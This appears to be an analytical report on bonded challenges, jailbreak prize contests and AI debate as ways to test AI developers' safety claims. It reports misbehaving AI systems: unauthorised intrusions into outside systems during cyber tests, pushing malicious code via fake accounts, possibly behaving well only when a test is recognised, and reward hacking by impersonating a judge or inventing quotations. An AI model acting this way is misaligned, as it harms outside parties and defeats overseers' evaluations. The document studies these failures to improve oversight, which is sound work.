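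A challenger could have used the runs to dispute Anthropic's third claim but would probably have lost. Anthropic could have replied that the behaviour was not pervasive, since Mythos 5 took no such actions in the other 34 runs. Anthropic could also have pointed out that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

Anthropic could also have defended itself by pointing to the word "unknown". Once AISI had published its findings, the misbehaviour was known, and Anthropic deals with known misalignment in a separate claim. Any challenger who discovered hidden misalignment would face the same reply, so a bonded assertion would have to give a date, such as "unknown to us on 15 July". By contrast, any one of the nine runs would have refuted a claim that Mythos 5 never acts against outsiders without permission.

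Even clear proof of hidden misalignment would not show that Anthropic was wrong to call it "very unlikely". If the phrase means a 2% chance, a developer that makes 50 such claims, all with the right probability, should expect one of the dangers to be real. A judge could learn more from a long record. If a developer made 20 independent claims and each danger did have a 2% chance of being real, there would be only about a 6% chance that two or more were real, so finding two would suggest that the developer was overconfident. But a developer that published two reports a year would take ten years to make 20 claims, and the claims would not be independent if each new model resembled the last.

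A bond could instead work like a bet at the developer's own odds. If the developer puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 2%, it could offer to pay a challenger $49,000 if the misalignment exists and collect $1,000 if it doesn't. If the chance were 2%, both sides would break even on average. A challenger who believed it was 10% would expect to gain $4,000.

In practice, the developer would pay only if someone found the misalignment before the bet ended. If existing misalignment had a 5% chance of being found by then, the same challenger would lose $750 on average. So even people who thought the danger was five times as likely as the developer's odds implied might not challenge them.

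Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra would rather have outside investigators develop and test their own hypotheses, then publish as much of the evidence as possible. A bonded challenge would be a poor way to fund this work because it pays only people who refute a claim. An investigator who found mildly worrying or reassuring evidence would earn nothing.

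### Rare failures and short windows

Suppose a model does something dangerous at random, once in every 100,000 uses. The chance that *n* independent trials all miss the failure is

(1 − 1/100,000)^*n*.

| Trials | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |
| 460,000 | 1% |

If people used the model 10 million times a day, the same failure would happen about 100 times a day.

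A clean result should therefore change people's minds only slightly unless the number of trials is very large. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the model had this flaw should lower that estimate to about 9% after 10,000 clean trials and to about 0.5% after 300,000. When a challenge window closes without a dispute, the public doesn't know how many trials outsiders ran, if any.

Developers can miss rare failures too, even with access to their own records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR.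 Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If Anthropic had posted a bond in July on the claim that there were only three, an outsider without the transcripts could not have shown that the claim was false. Anthropic found the mistake in its count partly because it was preparing for an outside review.

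### Prizes for breaking a safeguard

A claim of absence is much easier to contest when outsiders can try to produce the failure. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try this with its constitutional classifiers, filters meant to stop Claude from giving dangerous help, particularly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran the contest with HackerOne, a company that organises security testing. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that consistently gets past a model's defences with a single input.

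Anthropic had already tested a prototype on a smaller group. The Decoder (2025) reports that 183 people spent roughly 3,000 hours over two months trying to make Claude 3.5 answer ten prohibited questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that the prototype was expensive to run and refused too many harmless requests.

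The public contest used an updated version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%. In an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. For the first five days of the contest, no participant completed all eight levels. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

| | First round | Public contest |
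|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Prototype | Updated version |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Effort | About 3,000 hours | More than 300,000 chats |
| Prohibited questions | Ten | Eight |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

If Anthropic had posted a bond on the updated version with a three-day challenge window, it would have kept the money. The lack of a universal jailbreak in the first round was also a poor guide to the second, partly because the prototype blocked more requests than the updated version and partly because a different and larger group of people took part in the second round.

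In January 2026, Anthropic announced a successor to these classifiers that needs less compute. It reported that 1,700 hours of testing had found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The 2025 contest is a reason to be cautious about that result, since the prototype had survived almost twice as many hours of testing.

### A challenge without a bond

A prize works like a bonded challenge in which the challenger posts no bond and can lose only time and expenses. If these are worth *c*, the prize is *R* and the chance of winning is *p*, taking part pays when

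*p* > *c* / *R*.

Someone who spends 100 hours on a $15,000 prize and values their time at $50 an hour needs a one-in-three chance of winning to break even. If they also had to post a $15,000 bond, they would need a two-in-three chance, or (*B* + *c*) / (*B* + *R*). A prize without a bond therefore suits people who have a promising idea but don't yet know whether it will work.

Money was probably not the only motive in the first round. If one participant had won $15,000, the group would have averaged about $5 per person per hour. People may also have taken part out of curiosity or to build a reputation. The verifier's dilemma is less severe when people enjoy looking for the fault.

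A bond discourages bad submissions, so an organiser who doesn't require one needs a quick way to reject them. At five minutes each, reviewing the 300,000 chats by hand would have taken 25,000 hours.

The organiser also decides what counts as a success. Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak in the first round, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Under a rule that requires success on every question, someone who got nine dangerous answers out of ten would win nothing. A developer could avoid this by paying a smaller sum for each question that yields a dangerous answer and a larger one for a universal jailbreak.

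A prize also tests only the system that participants can reach. Anthropic first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web reports that until April 2026, Anthropic did not run the classifiers on its contractors' 133 million conversations with its models. A contest on a public demo could not have revealed this gap, even if nobody had ever broken the classifiers.

### Models that may recognise a test

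A participant in a jailbreak contest doesn't need to know whether the model thinks it is in a test, because instructions for making a weapon are dangerous either way. The model's belief does matter in a misalignment assessment, because a model that behaves well in tests might behave badly when it thinks the situation is real.

In the follow-up to AISI's July test, newer models did much less of what Mythos 5 had done, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. Both explanations predict the same good behaviour in the test, so the results alone can't show which is right.

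METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well the company's alignment assessment could detect problems, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

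Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses but never when it recognises a test. The chance that a challenger finds nothing depends heavily on how often the model can tell:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Failure rate in tests | Chance that 1,000 tests find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 90% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

A challenger in this position gains more from making tests realistic than from running more of them. If the model recognised 90% of tests instead of 99%, each test would be ten times as likely to expose the fault. Developers have an advantage because they can study records of real work, while outsiders usually have to invent their tasks.

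A developer could also use the model's beliefs to dismiss a failure. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models had been connected to the internet by mistake. A developer could say that such a model thought it was attacking a pretend target and would not have attacked a real one. To prevent this argument after a challenge, the terms would have to specify whether behaviour in a simulation counts.

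They would also have to limit what the challenger can tell the model to do. A jailbreaker wins by getting the model to comply with a harmful request. But if a challenger tells a model to sabotage a project and it obeys, this shows that the model follows harmful instructions, not that it would choose sabotage on its own. In less clear cases, a challenger might pressure the model or give it a goal that is hard to reach honestly. A judge would then have to decide how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from the prompt.

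### Longer windows

More time helps when a failure is rare but happens at random. If outsiders run 10,000 suitable trials a week, they have about a 10% chance of finding a one-in-100,000 failure in the first week and a 95% chance of finding it within 30 weeks.

Ordinary use of a model can also provide evidence. METR agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A challenge window of several months would let a judge consider such evidence. The developer could still release the model at the start of the window, as long as its bond remained at risk.

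The cost of a longer window depends mainly on the size of the bond. If the developer could earn 5% a year elsewhere, locking up $1 million would cost it $50,000 a year. If the window stayed open permanently, the developer would never get the money back, and the bonds would pile up as it released new models. A standing prize would be cheaper, because one fund could cover every model in use.

The terms would also have to specify which models the claim covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic, in its first report on sabotage risk, argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to some future models. A challenge window that opened with that report could have closed before outsiders had access to all the models the report covered, so each new model would need its own window.

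Outsiders can't find a failure that the model avoids whenever they test it, or one that occurs only where they can't look, however long the window stays open. Anthropic argues in the August report that catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is less likely to come from external use of its models than from use inside the company. A permanently open window would give the public more time to study external use but would not let them see what the models do inside Anthropic.

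## Debate: breaking a hard argument into parts a judge can check

Anthropic's case that its models have no severe hidden misalignment is a long argument, and few people could judge it as a whole. For problems like this, AI researchers have proposed debate, in which two AI systems dispute a claim in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each exchange is meant to narrow the disagreement until what remains is small enough for the judge to check, much as bisection narrows disputes about computations on Arbitrum.

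Researchers mainly want to use debate to train AI systems, by rewarding the winner. The same rules could settle a bonded challenge to a safety argument, with a person or an AI system on either side.

### Following one line of argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the basic game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In one example, about where to go on vacation, one system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge may prefer Bali until the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that decides the question, not every argument about every destination. The game works if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than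 to refute a lie".

Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, closely resembles bisection. Suppose a debater claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. It has to say how many are in each half. It might say 95 below 500, which is correct, and 75 above, when there are 73. Its opponent picks the false half, and they split it the same way. After about ten halvings, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime.

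Irving and colleagues proved that, in theory, a judge with little computing time can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This holds even if solving the problem directly would take billions of years. Without an opponent to point out errors, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers are quick to check.

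The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing that takes, and that the judge never makes mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research should focus on whether training can produce a model that gives the right answers, rather than accept the "tempting" conclusion that people could supervise AI models that solve such problems.

### A flaw that nobody can find

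*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports a serious problem from experiments with human debaters, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the other side had no practical way to locate.

Suppose a debater claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 89. The opponent can easily show that the third claim is false, since 83 × 97 = 8,051. Now suppose the debater makes the same kind of argument about a 617-digit number. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The opponent then knows that one of the ranges contains a factor but not which one. Dividing the ranges further doesn't help, because the opponent still has to guess at every step.

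Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge might learn to distrust arguments of this shape. But they found that people could build obfuscated arguments about all the physics questions they were studying, and that these were hard to tell apart from honest ones. Almost every step in an obfuscated argument is right, so a judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong, just as with an honest argument.

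Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to rule for the honest side, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even that confidence may not be enough, because an argument that needs all of its 100 steps has only a 37% chance of holding if each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong.

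### Why a bond doesn't help

Suppose a developer posts a bond on a 100-step safety argument. A challenger has good evidence that the conclusion is false and knows that exactly one step is wrong, but not which one. If the rules require the challenger to name the faulty step, a guess has a 1% chance of being right. If the challenger must also post a $100,000 bond, which is lost if the guess is wrong, and the reward is $50,000, guessing would lose $98,500 on average. Without the challenger's bond, a guess would be worth only $500 on average.

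The challenger could check the steps one by one. At $2,000 per check, finding the flaw would take about 50 checks on average and cost about $100,000, twice the reward. A larger reward could pay for that search, but not for a search through a trillion steps, or through steps that nobody knows how to check. On Arbitrum, Charlie doesn't have this problem because he has run the computation himself, so he always knows which half is wrong.

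The rules could instead let the challenger dispute the conclusion without naming a step. The judge would then have to decide the original question, which was too hard to judge as a whole. A dishonest challenger could also make the same vague objection to a sound argument. If the developer wins whenever nobody can find a flaw, a dishonest developer can win by making its argument hard to follow. Ruling against the developer in those cases would also defeat every honest developer with a long argument.

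### Writing out every step

One solution is "doubly-efficient debate", which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) introduced in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. One AI system writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. Its opponent names one step as wrong, and the judge rules only on that step. The opponent can find any flaw with about as much work as it took to write the argument. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, as long as small errors don't build up.

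For example, a researcher might ask an AI system whether caffeine helps students learn. The system finds the relevant studies, excludes those with clear flaws and analyses the rest. Suppose it excludes one study and predicts that 75% of people would agree that the study is flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters assess only that study. The system wins if close to 75% of them agree that the study is flawed.

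When people's judgements vary, the protocol calls for 192*d*² × log 100 judgements, where *d* is 150*K* and *K* measures how much a small change in people's answers could change the conclusion. This number is fixed for a given *K*, but it can be large. Even if *K* is only 1, it comes to about 20 million. The formula is there to make the proof work, and a practical version could probably use far fewer judgements. But the number grows with the square of *K*, so a conclusion that is ten times as sensitive needs 100 times as many judgements.

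The protocol assumes that AI systems can predict very accurately how people would judge each step, and that somebody can write out the argument in a form people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long to produce. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano note that human experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson.

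### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to handle arguments that are too long to write out. The side that doubts the argument no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to give reasonable odds:

1. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each of these is true.
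3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They then divide that claim in the same way.
4. When the claim is small enough, a human judge rules on it. If the prover was right about the direction of the estimator's error, it earns points in proportion to the size of the error. Otherwise, it loses points.

The prover can also earn points along the way by predicting how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with its earlier ones.

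Suppose the 100-step argument with one hidden flaw consists of ten groups of ten steps. The estimator knows that one step is wrong but not which one, so it gives each group a 90% chance of being sound and each step a 99% chance of being right. The prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it gains 0.01 points 99% of the time and loses 0.99 points 1% of the time, for an average of zero. The prover therefore gains nothing by obfuscating the argument, and the estimator can still report that the conclusion is false.

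But if the prover is honest and all 100 steps are right, it gains only 0.01 points on the last step, even though the estimator has rejected a true conclusion. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that don't depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number *ρ*. If each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most

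*ρ* × *ε*.

A conclusion that depends on all 100 steps has a *ρ* of 100, because one randomly placed error always overturns the conclusion but gives each step only a 1% chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies do. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to overturn it. If those ten are chosen at random, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 4. It would still be 4 with 600 studies in the same proportions, but a chain of 1,000 necessary steps would have a *ρ* of 1,000.

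The protocol also assumes that the honest prover can correctly answer every smaller claim. A prover with only a fragile argument will lose on average, even if its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but a developer with such an argument could lose a bond on a true claim. The guarantee also holds on average across many questions, which suits training better than a single dispute over a large bond.

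The claim can't have many parts at each stage, because the limit on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts. With ten parts, that factor is more than a billion. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error that the first version's definition of stability had caused in the main theorem.

There is some evidence that training doesn't produce the behaviour the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), AI systems trained on prover-estimator games learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information.

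### Whether debate helps real judges

Early experiments had mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research plans, concluded that debate did not do significantly better than asking a weak AI judge the question directly, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. Later results have been somewhat more encouraging.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on human judges. In the study, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each side got three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and about half of them started with a false belief about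 the general topic. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one. In all, 507 people took part.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Group of people, weighted vote after a debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

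The improvement for individuals is substantial, but guessing would be right half the time. With a judge who is right 58% of the time, even a challenger certain that a claim was false would have less than the two-thirds chance of winning needed under UMA's proportions. The result for groups suggests that a panel would be a better choice. Debate helped AI judges in some settings but not in others, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance.

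*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

Style as well as evidence can influence human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as unnecessary jargon or extra length. The tricks shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The researchers used only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an average debater's style might matter less.

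A critic is most useful when it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks its objections. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of AI models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with that answer. The weaker model was the judge. In three of the pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it was given the critic's argument as well as a defence of the answer, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic brought no benefit in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

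Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one written objection may be enough for some disputes. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to support a general rule.

The strongest result on training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve difficult maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge whose verdicts set the reward. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to fool the judge. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. When the same model also acted as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

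Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only when the judge rejected one, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques, so they limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Against a weaker judge, it invented quotations, and in that case letting the solver reply did help. Human challengers paid only for winning would have a similar incentive, and the threat of losing a bond would restrain them only if the judge could recognise a baseless objection.

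Each of these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong. Nobody has a comparable answer key for whether a new model is safe.

### Which parts of a safety argument can be split

Engineers in fields such as aviation have long written safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, and AI researchers have borrowed the idea. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a way to divide such an argument automatically, using a language model to split a claim into parts that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, the claim that an AI system has fixed a bug might become "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". A judge could settle the first part with a simple test. The second is harder to check because it is a claim that something is absent, and separating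 it from the first doesn't make it easier.

A developer's risk report would divide in a similar way. Some of Anthropic's known errors were about facts that a judge with the right records could have settled, such as which conversations its safeguards covered. Other parts of its argument depend on how the evidence fits together:

| Part of the argument | What a judge would need | Could a judge rule on it separately? |
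|---|---|---|
| The safeguards covered all contractors' conversations | Records of where they ran | Yes |
| The search for incidents included every transcript | A full list of transcripts and a list of those searched | Yes |
| Staff answered a survey as reported | The original responses | Yes |
| The tests resemble real use | Samples of both, and a standard for comparing them | Partly |
| The lines of evidence don't share a mistaken assumption | All the evidence together | No |
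| The remaining risk is low enough to accept | The whole argument, and a view on how much risk is tolerable | No |

The fifth row matters a lot for Anthropic's claim that hidden misalignment is very unlikely. In the earlier example with four independent lines of evidence, refuting one would raise the probability of hidden misalignment only from 1.2% to about 3.6%, so the claim might still hold. A judge who ruled on each line separately might never consider whether all four could fail together.

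Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, debaters can dispute both whether each smaller claim is true and whether the smaller claims support the conclusion. In a bonded challenge, the developer could put part of its bond on the claim that they support it. This would stop the developer from winning with true statements that prove very little, but the judge would still have to weigh the evidence as a whole.

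Training a model through debate doesn't remove the need for such judgements either. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer could argue that debate training had made an AI system trustworthy. It focuses on uses where a few bad actions could not cause extreme harm. Elasky and colleagues point out that the argument also depends on assumptions about how training turns out and whether debaters can obfuscate.

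Even the parts a judge could rule on separately require access to the evidence. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. But the debaters can show the judge a small piece of a large body of evidence, as long as the judge can be sure the piece is genuine. An AI challenger running on Anthropic's own computers could search hundreds of millions of private transcripts and show the judge only the one in dispute. Outsiders would need assurance that this challenger was really trying to find faults, especially if Anthropic had trained it.

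## A bonded challenge scheme for AI claims, worked through with numbers

A test score is much easier to judge than a whole safety argument, so it would be a sensible first claim to back with a bond. Suppose a developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve more than 20% of the tasks in a hacking test. Adding them to its next model would delay the release and cost the developer $100 million. The developer announces that the model stays below the limit and plans to release it without the extra safeguards. The amounts in this example are illustrative.

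### The claim

The developer posts a bond on this assertion:

*With its safeguards switched off, this version of our model solves no more than 20% of the test's tasks on average, whatever instructions and public tools a user gives it, at a cost of up to $50 per task. Methods that solve part of a task for the model don't count.*

This claim is eligible because one good counterexample refutes it, and someone outside the company can produce one. A claim that the model's overall risk is low would not be eligible, nor would a claim that relies on the developer's private records.

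The assertion covers what anyone can get out of the model, not just what the developer got. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully report a low score after testing its model badly. The limit of $50 per task should be at least what a serious attacker would spend. It also caps the cost of a 400-task retest at $20,000.

The bond covers only the score, not whether the test measures danger well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want.

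### Who may challenge, and with what access

Anyone may challenge except the developer's own staff and people involved in running the test or judging disputes. Competitors are allowed because nobody can know in advance who will find a method that works. Challengers must prove who they are and say who is funding them. This won't stop a developer from using a friend as a front, but it makes that riskier.

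Giving strangers a hacking model without safeguards would be dangerous, and the tasks have to stay private, so a neutral organisation, the keeper, holds the 800 tasks and has access to the model. Challengers send the keeper their instructions and tools, and the keeper runs them and reports the score. For $2,000, a challenger can first try a method on 40 practice tasks to get a rough idea of whether a full run is worth paying for. The developer doesn't learn who is preparing a challenge.

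A challenger has to score at least 24% on 400 tasks. This threshold is 4 points above 20% to allow for luck, because the standard error of a 20% score is 2 points. A model whose true average is 20% would reach 24% in just under 3% of runs. A model with a true average of 25% would reach it about 70% of the time, and a model with a true average of 30% would almost always reach it.

A 3% risk is too high if many people try, because with 20 challengers there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one succeeds by luck. The keeper therefore repeats any successful run on the other 400 tasks, at the developer's expense. Requiring 24% on both runs reduces the chance of a lucky win among 20 challengers to about 1%.

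### The challenge window

The window opens 30 days before release, when the keeper gets access to the model, and closes six months after release. The first 30 days matter most for safety, because a successful challenge can stop the release before anyone misuses the model. In the six months after release, outsiders have time to learn how the model behaves in ordinary use and to develop better methods from what they learn.

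Somebody may invent a much better hacking tool during those six months, so to be fair to the developer, the terms count only tools that were public on the day of release. The keeper would still publish a high score from a newer tool, since attackers could use that tool too, but the developer would keep its bond. The tested version has to stay available to the keeper throughout.

### The judge

The keeper's two runs determine the score, but they can't show whether a method solved part of a task for the model. Suppose a challenger's instructions list the usual steps for breaking into a company's network. One expert might see this as advice any competent attacker would have, while another might say the challenger did half the work.

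Three experts decide this question, drawn by lot from a list that the developer and an outside body agreed on before the claim was made, so neither side can pick a friendly panel after seeing the dispute. They receive the same fee whichever way they rule and must give written reasons. Unlike UMA's voters, they may not bet on the result, and they lose nothing if they are in the minority.

### Dividing a slashed bond

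If a successful challenger received the developer's whole bond, the developer could recover it by having a friend challenge first. UMA keeps half of the bond for this reason, but a developer who did this would then lose only $200 million of a $400 million bond, so the bond would deter it only as much as a $200 million loss.

A reward set as a share of the developer's bond also grows with that bond. With a $400 million bond, a reward of half would be $200 million. If the judge wrongly accepted 23% of baseless challenges, filing one would bring in $46 million on average, before any loss of the challenger's own bond. To make baseless challenges unprofitable, every challenger would have to post a bond of about $60 million, which would exclude nearly all of them.

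The scheme therefore pays the challenger a fixed reward and destroys the rest. A program on a blockchain can do this by sending tokens to an address that nobody controls. With ordinary money, the closest equivalent is a payment to the national treasury. If the money went to the keeper or to safety researchers instead, they would profit from rulings against developers. A developer might also get some of its money back indirectly, if it funded research that the developer would otherwise have paid for.

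A developer could game the scheme in two other ways. It might hear about a strong challenge and rush to file a copy, so challengers first submit a digital fingerprint of their method, and whoever submits the earliest one gets the reward. It might also arrange a weak challenge that is sure to fail, then announce that its claim has survived a dispute. A failed challenge therefore never prevents anyone else from bringing another.

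### What a challenger can expect

Suppose a challenger is certain that the claim is false, but the judge gets a fraction *e* of disputes wrong. With a reward *R*, a challenger's bond *B* and a run that costs *C*, the challenge earns on average

(1 − *e*)*R* − *eB* − *C*.

With UMA's proportions, the reward might be $50,000 and the challenger's bond $100,000. The run costs $20,000. If *e* is 23%, the result is

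$38,500 − $23,000 − $20,000 = −$4,500.

A challenger who is certainly right would therefore lose money on average.

The 23% comes from a study of how often AI safety researchers agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected experts' opinions on research proposals written by an AI model. They kept 92 pairs in which one expert clearly preferred one proposal, and estimated that other experts would agree with that choice 77% of the time. The remaining 23% is only a rough stand-in for an expert judge's error rate, because the experts compared research ideas rather than ruling on evidence.

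The true rate for a dispute could be higher, because Baig and colleagues removed the close calls, which people tend to fight over. Before any discussion or filtering, experts agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help: agreement across all judgements afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that an expert had discussed and felt strongly confident about, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. Keeping only pairs with a large gap in scores accounts for most of the remaining rise to 77%.

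There are also reasons to expect a lower error rate. The ten researchers in the study had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that ten minutes is not enough for a considered opinion, and a panel would have days. Two people can also disagree more often than either one is wrong. If both are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, they agree 77% of the time when each is right about 87% of the time. That would put *e* at 13% and turn the challenger's loss into a gain of about $10,000. But experts can agree and both be wrong. A second measure, which covered only 50 of the pairs, showed 83% agreement, and an error rate of 17% would be low enough to make the challenge profitable.

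Any of the following changes makes the sum positive:

| Change | Average result for a challenger who is right |
|---|---|
| None | −$4,500 |
| Error rate falls from 23% to 17% | +$4,500 |
| Cost of the run falls from $20,000 to $10,000 | +$5,500 |
| Challenger's bond falls from $100,000 to $25,000 | +$12,750 |
| Reward rises from $50,000 to $100,000 | +$34,000 |
| Reward rises to $100,000 and bond falls to $25,000 | +$51,250 |

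The challenger would break even if the error rate were 20%, the run cost $15,500, the challenger's bond were about $80,000, or the reward were about $56,000. Raising the reward is the easiest of these changes, because the developer's bond is far larger than any sum in the table.

A larger reward and a smaller bond could attract dishonest challengers, who might hide part of the solution in their instructions and hope the panel doesn't notice. They win only when the panel is wrong, so their average payoff is *eR* − (1 − *e*)*B* − *C*. With a $100,000 reward and a $25,000 bond, they would lose $16,250 on average, so the scheme can safely use those amounts.

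If three experts each rule wrongly 23% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of the panel is wrong about 13% of the time. With the new amounts, an honest challenger would gain about $63,000 on average and a dishonest one would lose about $28,000.

The terms could also let the panel return both bonds when it isn't confident, much as Baig and colleagues discarded uncertain judgements. Suppose the panel declined to rule on 40% of disputes and was wrong in 10% of the rest. Even with the original reward and bond, an honest challenger would gain $1,000 on average. But strong confidence was rare in the study, and a developer whose wording led to many undecided disputes would keep its money.

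These sums apply to people who already know the claim is false. Few people would pay to check a claim that is probably true, so the scheme also needs to pay someone a fixed fee to test every bonded claim.

### How large the developer's bond must be

The developer gains *V* from a false claim and loses its bond *S* if someone exposes the claim and the panel punishes it. If this happens with probability *q*, cheating loses money on average when

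*qS* > *V*.

The gain in this example is $100 million. If the developer can expect punishment for 30% of false claims, the bond has to exceed about $333 million. This assumes that the developer keeps the $100 million even when it loses the dispute, as it might if the ruling came months after the release. If a successful challenge always stopped the release before the developer gained anything, a bond of about $233 million would be enough.

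The 30% is the probability that someone challenges a false claim multiplied by the probability that the judge rules correctly. If the judge is right 77% of the time, challengers must contest about 39% of false claims. A perfect judge would reduce the necessary bond only to $257 million, while doubling the share of false claims that are challenged would cut the original bond in half, to $167 million. Money may therefore do more good if it is spent on finding false claims than on improving the judging.

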